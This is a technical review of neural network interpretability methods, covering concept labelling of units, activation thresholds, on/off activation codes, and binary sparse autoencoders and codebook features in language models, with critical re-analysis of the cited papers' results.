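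They also replaced the 256 units of the last convolutional layer with 256 random mixtures of them. The mixtures carry the same information, since a later layer could undo the mixing, but they matched 80% fewer distinct concepts. The labels therefore depend on the individual units, and a network could lose nearly all of its labels without losing accuracy.

The scores are now mainly of historical interest because they describe classifiers from 2017 or earlier. The method can also only find concepts that someone has labelled, a restriction that newer methods remove. *Open Vocabulary Compositional Explanations for Neuron Alignment* (2025) uses models to draw the concept masks. *LINE* (2026) uses a language model to propose labels, and tests some of them by editing images. When an image generator removed the volcano from a picture and kept the rest of the scene, the activation of the unit labelled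 "volcano" dropped to nearly zero. A high IoU can't establish that a unit responds to the volcano itself, because a unit that responds to smoke would also overlap with many volcanoes.

### Formulas instead of single labels

A single label can be too narrow. Network Dissection labelled one unit "bullring", but Mu and Andreas (2020), in *Compositional Explanations of Neurons*, found that it responded to sports fields other than football fields. They describe a unit by a logical formula, such as "(water OR river) AND NOT blue". Since the unit's mask and the concept masks are binary, a program can combine the concept masks position by position and calculate the formula's IoU as before.

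There are too many formulas to try them all. *Guaranteed Optimal Compositional Explanations for Neurons* (2025) estimates that a full search in Mu and Andreas's setting would take 2.8 × 10¹⁴ operations. Mu and Andreas used beam search instead, which repeatedly extends each of the ten best formulas with another concept and keeps the ten best results. This can miss the best formula if its first few concepts score badly, which the 2025 method is designed to avoid.

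For the 512 units in the last convolutional layer of a ResNet-18, the average IoU rose from 0.059 with single concepts to 0.099 with formulas of up to ten. Part of this gain comes from the method itself, because allowing longer formulas can't lower the best score. An OR can also join concepts that have nothing in common, so a higher score doesn't mean the unit has a single meaning. Mu and Andreas therefore inspected 128 units by hand and judged 31% to be polysemantic. In other cases, a strange formula described a unit with a coherent meaning. One unit matched "cradle OR autobus OR fire escape" and seemed to detect vertical rails, for which Broden had no label.

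They also applied the method to a network that reads two sentences and decides whether the first implies the second, contradicts it, or does neither. A unit counted as on if its activation was above zero, and the concepts included the words in each sentence. One unit favoured "contradiction" when "man" appeared in the first sentence but not the second. Such a rule works often enough to be useful in training, but it isn't a good reason to call two sentences contradictory. The units that formulas described best tended to be active when the network was less accurate, with a correlation of −0.60, whereas in the image classifier the correlation was +0.31. A unit may therefore be easy to describe because it relies on a crude shortcut.

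### Moving the threshold

In the lamp example, the label depends on the threshold. Suppose the whole image is also labelled "living room", so that this concept's mask is all ones.

| Threshold | Positions marked | IoU with lamp | IoU with living room |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 2 | 0.25 | 0.08 |
| 5 | 7 | 0.50 | 0.28 |
| 3 | 14 | 0.57 | 0.56 |
| 1 | 22 | 0.36 | 0.88 |

The unit's activations are the same in every row, but at the lowest threshold it would count as a living-room detector. Lower thresholds mark more of the image, which favours concepts that cover a large area.

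La Rosa, Gilpin and Capobianco (2023), in *Towards a fuller understanding of neurons with Clustered Compositional Explanations*, found a similar shift in real units. As they lowered the threshold from the top 0.5% of activations towards the top half, colours became more common among the labels and objects less common. Colours and objects cover similar areas on average, so area can't fully explain the shift. They conclude that units respond to different concepts at different levels of activation.

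Their method divides each unit's non-zero activations into five ranges and finds the best formula of up to three concepts for each range. This was practical because they found a way to rule out most formulas without calculating exact scores, which cut the time per unit from about an hour to less than two minutes. The table shows results for a ResNet-18. A generic label is one that the method also produces for untrained networks, such as "black OR blue OR grey". The last column shows the share of predictions that changed when the researchers removed the activations in that range.

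| Range of activations | Average IoU | Units with generic labels | Predictions changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (weakest) | 0.27 | 93% | 9.7% |
| 2 | 0.15 | 37% | 12.9% |
| 3 | 0.12 | 1% | 12.3% |
| 4 | 0.10 | 0% | 11.6% |
| 5 (strongest) | 0.09 | 0% | 13.8% |

The range with the least meaningful labels has the highest IoU, so IoU isn't a reliable way to choose a threshold. The last column supports La Rosa and colleagues' argument that weaker activations matter too. However, removing only the top 0.5% changed 12.9% of predictions, as many as removing the whole second range, which probably contains far more activations. The strongest activations therefore probably matter more individually.

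When La Rosa and colleagues considered all five activation ranges, they judged about 85% of units to be polysemantic, though they acknowledge that these judgements are subjective. One unit's labels included windmills, closets and amusement parks in different ranges. Some increase over the earlier 31% is unavoidable, because a unit's labels now have to share one theme across five ranges instead of within one.

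In *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons*, Oikarinen and Weng (2024) measured how much of a channel's effect comes from the images that activate it most. They switched off the channels of a ResNet-50 one at a time, recorded how the accuracy and loss changed for each image, and ranked the images by how strongly they activated the channel. The top 0.2% accounted for about 1.5% of the channel's total effect, the top 10% for 31%, and the top half for 77%. An image in the top 0.2% therefore has about eight times the effect of an average image, but there are too few such images to account for much of what the channel does. One channel responded to snow and skiing at high activations and to dog-like animals at lower ones, so a high threshold would have hidden its response to the animals.

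No threshold suits every purpose. A high threshold shows what a unit responds to most strongly and gives labels that are easier to recognise, while a low one covers more of the unit's effect but often gives vaguer labels. A label that changes when the threshold moves slightly isn't a reliable description of the unit.

### On/off codes for whole layers

For ReLU units, zero is a natural threshold, because a unit at or below it passes nothing on. Davel, Theunissen and colleagues (2020), in *DNNs as Layers of Cooperating Classifiers*, write the function as

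ReLU(a) = a × T(a)

where T(a) is 1 if a > 0 and 0 otherwise. They describe a network as two systems working together, a discrete one that consists of the switches T and a continuous one that consists of the values a. Either can serve as the basis for a classifier.

Mouton and Davel (2022), in *Exploring layerwise decision making in DNNs*, recorded which units in each layer were on or off as a string of zeros and ones, called a code. They trained fully connected networks of up to ten hidden layers on MNIST and on Fashion-MNIST, using 55,000 training images from each. They then trained a decision tree on each layer's codes. Each tree tests whether one unit is on, then another, until it reaches a class. These are the averages over three MNIST networks with ten layers of 100 units.

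| Hidden layer | Different codes | Questions in the tree | Tree's accuracy on new images |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 54,739 | 4,682 | 89.6% |
| 2 | 52,265 | 1,341 | 95.7% |
| 3 | 26,357 | 184 | 97.5% |
| 4 | 5,236 | 33 | 97.8% |
| 5 | 900 | 14 | 97.9% |
| 10 | 196 | 9 | 97.8% |

In the first layer, nearly every image has its own code, while in deep layers many images of the same digit share one. After Mouton and Davel discarded every code shared by fewer than 1,000 images, the tenth layer had 15 codes left, and a tree trained on them was still 95.8% accurate. The networks trained on Fashion-MNIST followed the same general pattern.

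The trees for the deep layers are small enough to read and about as accurate as the network, but they explain little about how it recognises digits. A tree needs at least nine yes/no questions to separate ten classes, and the tree for the tenth layer has exactly nine. By that depth the network has already recognised the digit, and the tree only decodes the result. Most of the recognition happens in the first few layers, whose trees have hundreds or thousands of questions.

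To relate the trees to the images, Mouton and Davel attached two heatmaps to each question. One is the average of the training images that reach the question with the unit on, and the other is the average of those with it off. In the last layer's tree, the first unit was on only for zeros, so its "on" heatmap looks like a blurred 0. In the fifth layer, some heatmaps showed a few oddly written digits that the tree had to separate from the rest. The averages show which images switch a unit on, but not which pixels are responsible. Mouton and Davel suggest replacing them with methods that estimate the importance of pixels.

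### Bit vectors and Quant-CAM

In *Binarized activations for post-hoc interpretability and representation analysis in deep neural networks*, a doctoral thesis at Colorado State University, Jamil (2025) argues for analysing much larger networks through their on/off patterns, called bit vectors. Jamil argues that magnitudes mix up whether a unit takes part with how strongly it fires, and that they change when a layer is rescaled. Bit vectors also take up about 60 times less space. Replacing a standard 32-bit number with a single bit saves a factor of 32, so the rest must come from something else, such as a larger original format. Smaller files reduce the resources needed to analyse many images, but a person still has just as many units to interpret.

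The thesis uses bit vectors to rank channels by importance and to compare networks trained with and without labels. It also introduces Quant-CAM, a class activation mapping method that produces heatmaps of the image areas that matter for a classification. Class activation mapping methods take a weighted sum of a layer's channel maps. Score-CAM, a 2020 method of this kind, finds each channel's weight by masking the image with that channel's map and measuring the classifier's confidence in the result. The last convolutional layer of a ResNet-50 has 2,048 channels, so Score-CAM needs 2,048 runs of the network for each image.

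Researchers often compare such heatmaps using two tests. The deletion test removes pixels in order of the importance the heatmap assigns them and tracks the classifier's confidence, which should fall quickly. The insertion test adds pixels in the same order, and confidence should rise quickly. Each score is the area under the confidence curve. On ResNet-50, Quant-CAM beat Score-CAM by 8% in deletion and 2% in insertion, and took minutes instead of hours. It was about as good as gradient-based methods.

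The full thesis is embargoed until January 2028, and its public abstract doesn't explain how Quant-CAM turns bits into weights or whether the 8% is a relative difference. If it is, the gain is small in absolute terms, since good deletion scores on this network are around 0.13. Score-CAM is also fairly easy to beat on speed. *SVD-Fusion CAM* (2026) found it about eight times slower than gradient-based methods, and *Class Activation Mapping in Explainable Computer Vision* (2026), a review, lists several successors that are faster or more accurate. The more interesting result is that a method based on bits can match methods that use magnitudes.

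*SIDU* (Muddamsetty, Jahromi and Moeslund, 2020) had already provided some evidence for this. It binarised the channel maps of a ResNet-50's last convolutional layer, enlarged them, and used them to mask the image. The resulting heatmaps scored slightly better than those of RISE, which uses random masks (0.658 against 0.636 for insertion, and 0.134 against 0.135 for deletion). One eye specialist also preferred them for 84% of 100 retinal images, and another for 93%. But the paper didn't compare binarised maps with the same maps left unbinarised, so the advantage may come from using the network's own maps instead of random masks. Enlarging the maps after binarising also gave them values between 0 and 1, so the masks weren't strictly binary.

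*Dual Graphs of Polyhedral Decompositions for the Detection of Adversarial Attacks* (2022) uses bit vectors to detect images that someone has altered to fool a classifier, and suggests sorting activations into several levels instead of two. *Topological Signatures of ReLU Neural Network Activation Patterns* (2025) studies the graph that activation patterns form.

### Same code, different answers

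The network still computes with magnitudes, so it can give different answers to two inputs that have the same code. Suppose one unit's activation is the score for "3", another's is the score for "5", and the higher score determines the answer. Activations of 4 and 1 give the answer 3, while activations of 1 and 4 give the answer 5, but the code is 11 in both cases.

In one of Mouton and Davel's narrower networks, an MNIST network with 20 units per layer, four unusual 5s had the same fifth-layer code as 3,221 images of a 3. The network was trained until it classified every training image correctly, and everything after the fifth layer depends only on that layer's activations, so it must have used their magnitudes to tell those 5s from the 3s. A decision tree that receives only the code labels all of these images as 3s. In the wider MNIST networks, with 100 units per layer, no two digits shared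 a code. The code was therefore enough to identify the digit, but those networks may still have used the magnitudes.

The same caution applies when a new classifier works well on binarised activations, or when another network can rebuild the image from them. Either result shows that the binary pattern contains the information, but the original network may get it from the magnitudes instead. A more direct test is to put the simplified activations back into the network and see whether its outputs change, as Göring and colleagues did with average magnitudes.

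Oikarinen and Weng predict a unit's activation, without binarising it, from a weighted sum of concepts such as w₁ × dog + w₂ × pet, where each concept's value is the probability that it appears in the image. To test an explanation, they replace the unit's real activation with the predicted one and measure the effect on the network. By this measure, their explanations scored more than three times as high as those of earlier methods, including Network Dissection. The formula is harder to read than a single label, but it predicts how strongly the unit will respond.

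## Are binary features of language models easier to interpret?

Binarising a trained network's own units can't separate meanings that share a unit. Researchers who study language models therefore often rewrite a layer's activations in terms of many more features than the layer has units, hoping that each feature will have a single meaning. These features normally vary in strength. Several groups have tried restricting them to on or off, with conflicting results.

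### Sparse autoencoders and transcoders

At each layer, a language model represents each token as a vector x, a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that learns to rebuild x from a few active features. In a common version, which *From Error Prediction to Causal Influence* (2026) describes, it computes

z = ReLU(W_enc(x − b_dec) + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec z + b_dec

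and training minimises

‖x − x̂‖² + λ × (sum of the entries of z)

The vector z lists the strength of every feature, and x̂ is the rebuilt activation. Each column of W_dec is the direction that one feature adds to x̂. The last term of the loss penalises total strength, so most features stay at zero. Suppose that for the word "oven" the "cooking" feature has strength 2.0, the "French" feature has strength 0.3, and all others are zero. Then x̂ is b_dec plus 2.0 times the cooking direction plus 0.3 times the French direction.

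A top-k autoencoder keeps the k largest entries of z and sets the rest to zero instead of using a penalty. A transcoder has the same structure, but it takes the input of one of the model's components, such as an MLP block (a pair of layers that processes each token separately), and predicts that component's output.

Quirke and colleagues mostly used skip-transcoders, which add a direct linear path from input to output:

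ŷ = W_dec TopK(W_enc x + b_enc) + W_skip x + b_dec

After applying the top-k rule, the binary sparse coders set every remaining positive value to 1. Each active feature then adds its direction at full length, so the "French" feature can't contribute a small amount to "oven". In a binary skip-transcoder, the skip term W_skip x remains real-valued, so the binary features don't account for the whole prediction.

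Binary features form a concept map over the text, with one position for each token and one channel for each feature. But a mark at a word may not be about that word, because by the time g has computed x, attention layers may have copied information from any earlier word into that position. *Codebook Features* (Tamkin, Taufeeque and Goodman, 2023) reports a feature for fighting that was on at "the" in the phrase "fighting over the thread" but off at "fighting". The map therefore lacks the locality that made the marks in *Sparling* easier to trust.

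### What weak activations can hide

A feature may have a clear meaning only when it is strongly active. Quirke and colleagues describe a feature in SmolLM2-135M, a language model with 135 million parameters. They divided the feature's activations into ten groups by strength. In the top seven groups, it fired inside docstrings, the explanatory text in Python code. In the bottom three, it also fired in contexts unrelated to code. Someone who looked only at the strongest examples would wrongly conclude that the feature fires only in docstrings.

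The model could be using these weaker activations. Tamkin and colleagues point out that a later layer can get three separate signals from one number x by comparing x, 2x − 1 and 5x − 7. The first is largest when x is below 1, the second when x is between 1 and 2, and the third when x is above 2. One feature could therefore stand for three unrelated things. In *Scaling Interpretable Transformers with Parity Bottleneck Layers*, Mack, Tou and colleagues (2026) found a simple case of this in a model whose features could be positive or negative. A feature's positive and negative activations usually had unrelated meanings, so the researchers counted each feature as two.

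The strength of an activation can also be meaningful, though. One of Gao and colleagues' small code models calculated the depth of nested lists by averaging a signal for opening brackets over all the preceding text, so the value shrank as the list grew longer. The researchers therefore predicted that the model would close very long nested lists with one bracket instead of two, and it did. A map of zeros and ones wouldn't have shown the gradual decline that led them to this prediction.

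### Testing on/off features

Quirke and colleagues compared binary and continuous coders on SmolLM2-135M, with k ranging from 16 to 128 and three training runs for each setting. They trained the binary coders with a sigmoid straight-through estimator. In a variant, they used the Gumbel-softmax method instead. This was unstable with the top-k rule, so they divided the features into k groups and kept the largest feature in each.

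To measure what binarising lost, they replaced the language model's activations with the coder's output. Both kinds of coder made the model's next-token predictions worse, the binary ones more so.

To measure interpretability, the researchers tested how well another language model, Llama 3.1, could describe 100 features in each of four layers. For each feature, Llama wrote a short explanation based on 40 passages in which the feature was active, drawn from all levels of activation strength. It then used the explanation to classify 50 new passages that activated the feature and 50 random passages that didn't. In the detection test, it classified whether a passage activated the feature. In the fuzzing test, it classified whether a highlighted token did.

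The score is

F₁ = 2 × TP / (2 × TP + FP + FN)

where TP is the number of activating examples that Llama identified, FP is the number of false alarms and FN is the number of misses. If Llama identifies 40 of the 50 activating passages and raises 10 false alarms, F₁ is 80/100 = 0.80. Answering "yes" to everything would give 100/150 = 0.67, so a score of 0.67 is much less impressive than it looks.

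In the fuzzing test, the binary features scored at least as well as the continuous ones on average, in every layer and at every k. But when the researchers weighted each feature by how often it fired, the binary features often did worse.

For example, suppose nine features each fire on 1% of tokens and score 0.9, while a tenth fires on 50% of tokens and scores 0.5. The plain average is 0.86, but the average weighted by firing rate is 0.56. The weighted average is the better guide for someone who wants to read the map, because it estimates how well a person could explain a randomly chosen 1 in the map. The plain average estimates this for a randomly chosen feature.

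The real coders showed the same pattern. In layer 9, the most frequent binary feature fired on more than half of all tokens and had no apparent meaning, while no continuous feature fired on more than 10%. Quirke and colleagues suggest that the information once held in weak activations moved into these frequent features. They conclude that polysemanticity may be impossible to remove, because it reappears elsewhere, and they don't recommend binary sparse coders for most purposes.

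They didn't test this explanation directly. One test would be whether the frequent binary features predict the strengths of the continuous features for the same tokens. If they do, the frequent features may work like the digits of a number, each of which means little without the others. That would still make the map hard to read, but it wouldn't mean that the features combine unrelated concepts.

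The hard-to-explain features still matter to the language model's predictions. Quirke and colleagues sorted the binary features of layer 9 by fuzzing score, divided them into groups that fired equally often in total, and removed one group at a time. The groups mattered about equally, except for two with very high scores, which mattered more.

### Results that don't fit the conclusion

Quirke and colleagues also ran the comparison once on SmolLM2-1.7B, with k = 32. These are the average scores over four layers.

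| Test | Binary | Continuous |
|---|---|---|
| Fuzzing, plain average | 0.880 | 0.779 |
| Detection, plain average | 0.839 | 0.670 |
| Fuzzing, weighted by frequency | 0.801 | 0.658 |
| Detection, weighted by frequency | 0.702 | 0.670 |

In this run, the binary features did better on every measure, including the weighted ones. If weak activations always turned into frequent, meaningless features, the weighted scores should have been worse here too. But a single run is weak evidence, and the weighted averages are especially unreliable. If only a few of a layer's thousands of features fire very often, a sample of 100 may miss them all or include one that dominates the average. This run also used a different optimiser (the rule that turns gradients into weight changes) from most of the smaller coders, so model size isn't the only possible explanation.

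The sparse probing results were also better for binary features than the paper's text suggests. Sparse probing tests whether a simple classifier can recognise a labelled concept from only a few features. According to the text, binary features did worse than continuous ones at first, but better after the coders were fine-tuned to preserve the language model's predictions. The published scores for SmolLM2-135M don't match that account.

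| Layer | Continuous | Binary | Continuous, fine-tuned | Binary, fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 69.4 | 64.5 | 69.1 | 64.0 |
| 9 | 60.3 | 66.9 | 60.4 | 67.8 |
| 18 | 64.7 | 68.2 | 66.4 | 68.9 |
| 27 | 74.7 | 76.4 | 74.5 | 77.3 |
| Average | 67.3 | 69.0 | 67.6 | 69.5 |

Binary features already scored higher in three of the four layers before fine-tuning. In layer 0, they scored lower both before and after fine-tuning. Fine-tuning therefore didn't reverse the result, and most scores barely changed. The Gumbel-softmax version had the highest average score, 70.7, and didn't have the weakness in layer 0. Each score comes from three runs, so some of these differences could be due to chance, but the results give no reason to think that binarising makes concepts harder to find.

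### How far to trust the scores

A perfect score doesn't guarantee a correct explanation. The explanation that one binary feature fires on "search" and related words scored perfectly in both tests. When Quirke and colleagues read the passages themselves, they found several uses of these words that didn't activate the feature. The test had missed this because its non-activating passages were random, and random passages rarely contain the word "search". Passages that contained the word without activating the feature would have been a harder test.

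A more general problem is that a high interpretability score shows that someone can describe when a feature fires, but not that the model uses the feature. Mack and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Heap and colleagues in which sparse autoencoders trained on language models with random weights scored nearly as well as those trained on real models. A language model with random weights hasn't learned any concepts, but its activations still depend on the words in the text, and a feature that follows certain words is easy to describe. Mack and colleagues also cite a 2026 study by Korznikov and colleagues in which autoencoders with partly random features matched fully trained ones on automated interpretability, sparse probing and editing tests.

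### Penalising entropy

Cho, Yang and colleagues use a different kind of binary autoencoder in *Binary Autoencoder for Mechanistic Interpretability of Large Language Models*. It has no top-k rule, so any number of units can be on for a token. A unit is on when its weighted sum is zero or more. The autoencoder has four times as many units as there are numbers in x. Training minimises the reconstruction error plus two penalties calculated over a batch of 512 activation vectors.

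The first penalty is the total entropy of the units. A unit that is on for a fraction p of the batch has an entropy of

−p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

The first penalty is on each unit's entropy. A unit that is on with probability p has an entropy of 1 bit when p = 0.5 and 0.08 bits when p = 0.01, so this penalty favours units that are nearly always off or nearly always on. The second penalty adds up the absolute covariance of every pair of units, which discourages units from firing together.

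The printed formula for the first penalty, −Σ p log₂ p, omits the term for zeros. A unit that is on 90% of the time and one that is on 10% of the time are equally unpredictable, each with an entropy of 0.47 bits. The printed formula gives 0.14 for the first and 0.33 for the second, so it would penalise the second more.

The omission is probably a mistake in the paper, not in the experiments. In one test, Cho and colleagues took r perpendicular directions in a space of 2,048 dimensions and built each vector by flipping a fair coin for each direction and adding up the directions whose coins came up heads. The true entropy is r bits. With one unit for each coin, the printed formula would give r/2, but the reported estimates closely matched r for r up to 512. Without the two penalties, the estimates were clearly too high.

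Even with the full formula, adding up the entropies of single units gives only an upper limit on the entropy of the whole pattern:

H(m₁, …, mₙ) ≤ H(m₁) + … + H(mₙ)

The two sides are equal only if the units are independent. If two units always agree and each is on half the time, the sum is 2 bits, but the pair carries only 1 bit. The covariance penalty discourages such duplication, but it can miss dependence among three or more units. Suppose m₁ and m₂ are independent coin flips and m₃ is on when exactly one of them is on. Every pair has zero covariance and the sum is 3 bits, but the units carry only 2 bits because any two determine the third.

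The coin-flip test can't reveal this problem because its coins are independent. It used 65,536 vectors, so identifying one of them takes only 16 bits. An estimate of 512 bits therefore describes the random process that produced the vectors, and it is right only because the units are independent. The data also suited the method unusually well because each vector was already a sum of on/off directions, a form that activations in a language model may not have.

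Cho and colleagues then estimated the entropy of activations in Llama 3.2-1B, a model with about one billion parameters. They used 262,144 passages and trained a separate autoencoder for each layer and token position studied. The estimate grew with the number of preceding tokens, then levelled off. In deeper layers it was higher and levelled off later. They interpret the levelling off as a limit on how much information about the context each layer can hold. In another experiment, the model classified the sentiment of film reviews, and the entropy at the final token fell when the prompt included more worked examples. They suggest that the examples help the model discard irrelevant information.

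Both interpretations are plausible, but the estimates have two sources of error. The sum is too high if the units depend on one another, and too low if the code leaves out some of the information in the activations. A change in either error could look like a change in how much information the layer holds.

### Counting interpretable features

Cho and colleagues also compared their features with those of several continuous coders. They scored features with their own method, in which GPT-4.1 looks at five tokens that strongly activate a feature, describes what they have in common, and judges whether other activating tokens fit the description. The score is the share that fit. These are the results for their autoencoder and a top-k autoencoder, which was generally the strongest competitor.

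| Model and layer | Top-k: active features | Top-k: average score | Binary: active features | Binary: average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2-1B, layer 5 | 3,531 | 0.445 | 3,012 | 0.439 |
| Llama 3.2-1B, layer 9 | 3,179 | 0.461 | 4,675 | 0.394 |
| Llama 3.2-1B, layer 11 | 3,417 | 0.452 | 5,464 | 0.382 |
| Llama 3.2-1B, layer 14 | 2,702 | 0.418 | 6,120 | 0.323 |
| Llama 3.2-3B, layer 20 | 3,234 | 0.425 | 9,308 | 0.348 |

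They conclude that their autoencoder finds the largest number of interpretable features. This is true in the four deeper layers but not in layer 5, where the top-k autoencoder found 2,763 and theirs 2,449. The standard is also very low, because a feature counts as interpretable if even one of the tested tokens fits its description. The binary features had lower average scores in every layer.

Cho and colleagues respond that their autoencoder also finds complex features that are hard to put into words, and that its average is the highest when its worst features are excluded. In layer 11, its best 3,500 features average 0.574, compared with 0.452 for the whole top-k set. But this comparison removes low-scoring features only from the binary autoencoder. Removing the top-k features that scored zero leaves 2,684, which average about 0.575. The average quality is then the same, and the binary autoencoder's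 advantage is about 800 extra features.

Some of the low scores are due to errors in the scoring. One feature fired on the letters "em" in words such as "trembled" and in "lem me". GPT-4.1 described it as about trembling or shaking, and it scored zero. A person looking at the marked letters would probably notice the pattern at once.

The researchers report no significant difference in reconstruction loss between their autoencoder and the others, but the top-k autoencoder's loss was between half and four-fifths of their autoencoder's in every layer. An ordinary autoencoder with a sparsity penalty had a far lower loss in some layers, by a factor of 30 in layer 9 and over 1,000 in layer 14. Its penalty had a very small weight, so its loss may be low because it kept many features active.

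To recover lost detail, Cho and colleagues combined several bits into one number before decoding. With three bits, the pattern 1, 0, 1 becomes (1 + 0 + 4)/7 ≈ 0.71, and the decoder multiplies a single direction by that value. In layer 11, going from one bit to four cut the reconstruction loss by 40%, but the number of active features fell from 5,464 to 2,841. They suggest that a concept with many degrees, such as brightness, needs several on/off features but only one graded feature. If so, some of the extra features in the table are levels of the same concept, and a higher count doesn't mean the autoencoder found more concepts. With four bits, each feature has 16 levels, so the decoder no longer receives a binary map.

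### Why the two studies disagree

Quirke and colleagues found that binarising produced very frequent features, while Cho and colleagues report that their binary autoencoder avoids them. The two methods both use binary values but otherwise have little in common.

| | Quirke and colleagues | Cho and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Language models | SmolLM2, 135 million and 1.7 billion parameters | Llama 3.2, 1 and 3 billion parameters |
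| What the coder predicts | mainly the output of an MLP block | the activations it receives |
| Ones per token | at most k | no fixed limit |
| Penalty on frequent features | none | entropy and covariance |
| Scoring includes tokens where the feature is off | yes | no |

The training objective is the most likely reason. Under a top-k rule, a feature that fires on half of all tokens incurs no extra penalty, provided that it lowers the error more than the feature it displaces. An entropy penalty adds a full bit for the same feature. The covariance penalty may discourage it even more, because in a batch of 512, unrelated units appear slightly correlated by chance, and the effect is larger for units that are often on. For a unit that is on half the time, alongside 8,191 independent units that are each on 1% of the time, chance covariances would add nearly 30 to the penalty, while entropy would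 add 1. Both penalties have the same weight by default.

The scoring method may also hide frequent features. It needs a strength for each feature, which a binary code doesn't provide, so Cho and colleagues calculate how surprising each unit's value is:

β = log₂ |m − p|

where m is the unit's value and p is how often it is on. A unit that is on 2% of the time scores −0.03 when it is on. One that is on 60% of the time scores −1.32 when it is on and −0.74 when it is off. For each token, only the ten units with the highest β count as active. A frequent unit will therefore rarely be among them, and when it is, it may well be off. If the published activation frequencies use the same ranking, frequent features would seem to disappear even if the autoencoder had learned them.

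The choice of ranking also affects the number of active features. When Cho and colleagues rescaled the strengths in an ordinary sparse autoencoder before ranking them, without changing the autoencoder itself, the count rose from 1,914 to 3,161 in layer 9 but fell from 2,065 to 744 in layer 11. The larger counts for the binary autoencoder may therefore be partly due to the ranking, which favours rare units.

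Continuous coders also learn very frequent features. *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* (2025) studies continuous features that fire on more than 10% of tokens in another model, Gemma 2 2B, and argues that they aren't mere errors. Finding out whether binarising makes such features more common would require training binary and continuous coders with the same entropy penalty and scoring both in the same way, which neither study did.

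### Putting the code inside the model

Sparse autoencoders and transcoders describe a model that works without them. Tamkin and colleagues instead changed the model so that parts of it had to use an on/off code. They added a codebook, a list of learned vectors called codes, after selected components. The codebook finds the k codes whose directions are most similar to the component's output a and replaces a with their sum:

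a → c₁ + c₂ + … + c_k

Each code is either in the sum or absent, with no strength attached. The researchers then fine-tuned the whole model to work under this restriction, using a straight-through estimator.

Choosing 8 codes from 10,000 conveys about 91 bits. The largest model tested has 410 million parameters and 16 attention heads (parts that copy information between tokens) in each layer. With one codebook per head, the codes convey 1,456 bits per layer. An ordinary vector of 1,024 numbers at 16 bits each takes up 16,384 bits.

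This restriction reduced accuracy only moderately. The table shows how often the models predicted the next token of Wikipedia text correctly.

| Model | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| 410 million parameters, no codebooks | 50.5% |
| Codebooks on attention heads, k = 64 | 48.4% |
| Codebooks on attention heads, k = 8 | 46.7% |
| Codebooks on MLP blocks, k = 100 | 42.5% |
| 160 million parameters, no codebooks | 46.8% |

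With k = 8, the codebooks reduced accuracy about as much as switching to a model less than half the size. Dividing the output of MLP blocks into 16 parts, each with its own codebook and 64 active codes, raised accuracy to 48.5%.

Fine-tuning the model was essential. When Tamkin and colleagues froze the model and trained only the codebooks, accuracy was 31.2%, compared with 46.2% on the same tests when they also fine-tuned the model. When they trained the codebooks only to reconstruct the activations, as a sparse autoencoder does, accuracy was 28.4%. This is direct evidence that binarising a finished network overstates how much accuracy a network loses when it can adjust to the binary layer. However, the codes from a fine-tuned model explain that model, not the original one.

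Some information can still bypass the codes. The codebooks restrict what a component adds to the residual stream, but not the stream itself, which is the running total that carries each token's representation from layer to layer. If only the attention heads have codebooks, the MLP blocks still add real-valued vectors to the stream.

### Do the codes mean anything?

To compare codes with known concepts, Tamkin and colleagues trained a small model on sequences from an artificial machine that moved between 100 states, each written as two digits. Codes in the MLP layers identified states with an average precision of 97.1%, so when such a code was on, the machine was nearly always in the matching state. The best single neurons averaged 70.5%. Each layer had 128 neurons, but its codes could distinguish hundreds of combinations of a state and a digit.

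When the researchers replaced the codes for one state with those for another in all the relevant MLP layers, the model's predictions changed almost completely to those for the new state. The model therefore used these codes as their labels suggest. But this model was the most restricted, with one active code in each codebook, and only 64% of the moves it generated were legal, compared with 97% for the original. With 128 active codes, 96% were legal, but a person would have many more codes to interpret.

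For ordinary text, the evidence that codes are meaningful is more selective. Tamkin and colleagues found codes for months, names beginning with B and years in the 2000s. These codes matched simple text patterns with over 30% higher precision than the best neurons. But they chose codes that looked easy to interpret and then wrote the patterns to fit them, which they acknowledge could favour the codes. They also write in a Stanford AI Lab article that many codes in the larger model look uninterpretable at a glance.

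They also tested whether switching on a code could change the topic of generated text. They looked for codes that were on for more than half the tokens in a passage and seemed to follow its topic, then forced these codes on at every token. The table shows the percentage of texts from the larger model that mentioned the topic.

| Topic | Without steering | One code replaced in each codebook | All codes replaced |
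|---|---|---|---|
| Video games | 2.5% | 55.0% | 75.0% |
| Football | 7.5% | 47.5% | 95.0% |
| Films | 27.5% | 42.5% | 90.0% |
| Songs | 20.0% | 32.5% | 85.0% |

The codes clearly influence the topic, and on/off codes are convenient for steering because nobody has to decide how strongly to activate them. But the test was crude. It counted a text as being about video games if the text contained the word "game", and every percentage is a multiple of 2.5, which suggests about 40 texts per topic. The experiment also didn't compare the codes with graded features, so it doesn't show that binarising made steering easier.

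Later researchers have mostly tried to reduce the computation such models need or make them less restrictive. *Self-Ablating Transformers* (2025) criticises codebooks for changing the model's structure and slowing it down. Tamkin and colleagues found that codebooks slowed the 410-million-parameter model's text generation to about half its normal speed with a fast search for the nearest codes, and to less than a third without it.

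Mack and colleagues trained models from scratch with a sparse bottleneck before every MLP block, so that each block receives only the active features. To save memory, their method calculates the feature directions from a formula instead of storing them, but they estimate that training still takes 8 to 14 times as much compute as training an ordinary model of similar ability. In three tasks, changing the model's answer took fewer edits to these features than to those of a sparse autoencoder. However, the features scored lower on automated interpretability, at 0.80 against 0.86 for a top-k autoencoder.

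These features vary in strength, so the bottleneck doesn't prevent the model from storing several meanings in one feature. Mack and colleagues didn't try restricting the strengths to 0 and 1, and Tamkin and colleagues didn't try letting their codes vary in strength. Either experiment would isolate the effect of binarising when a model can adapt to its features, because the rest of the bottleneck would stay the same.
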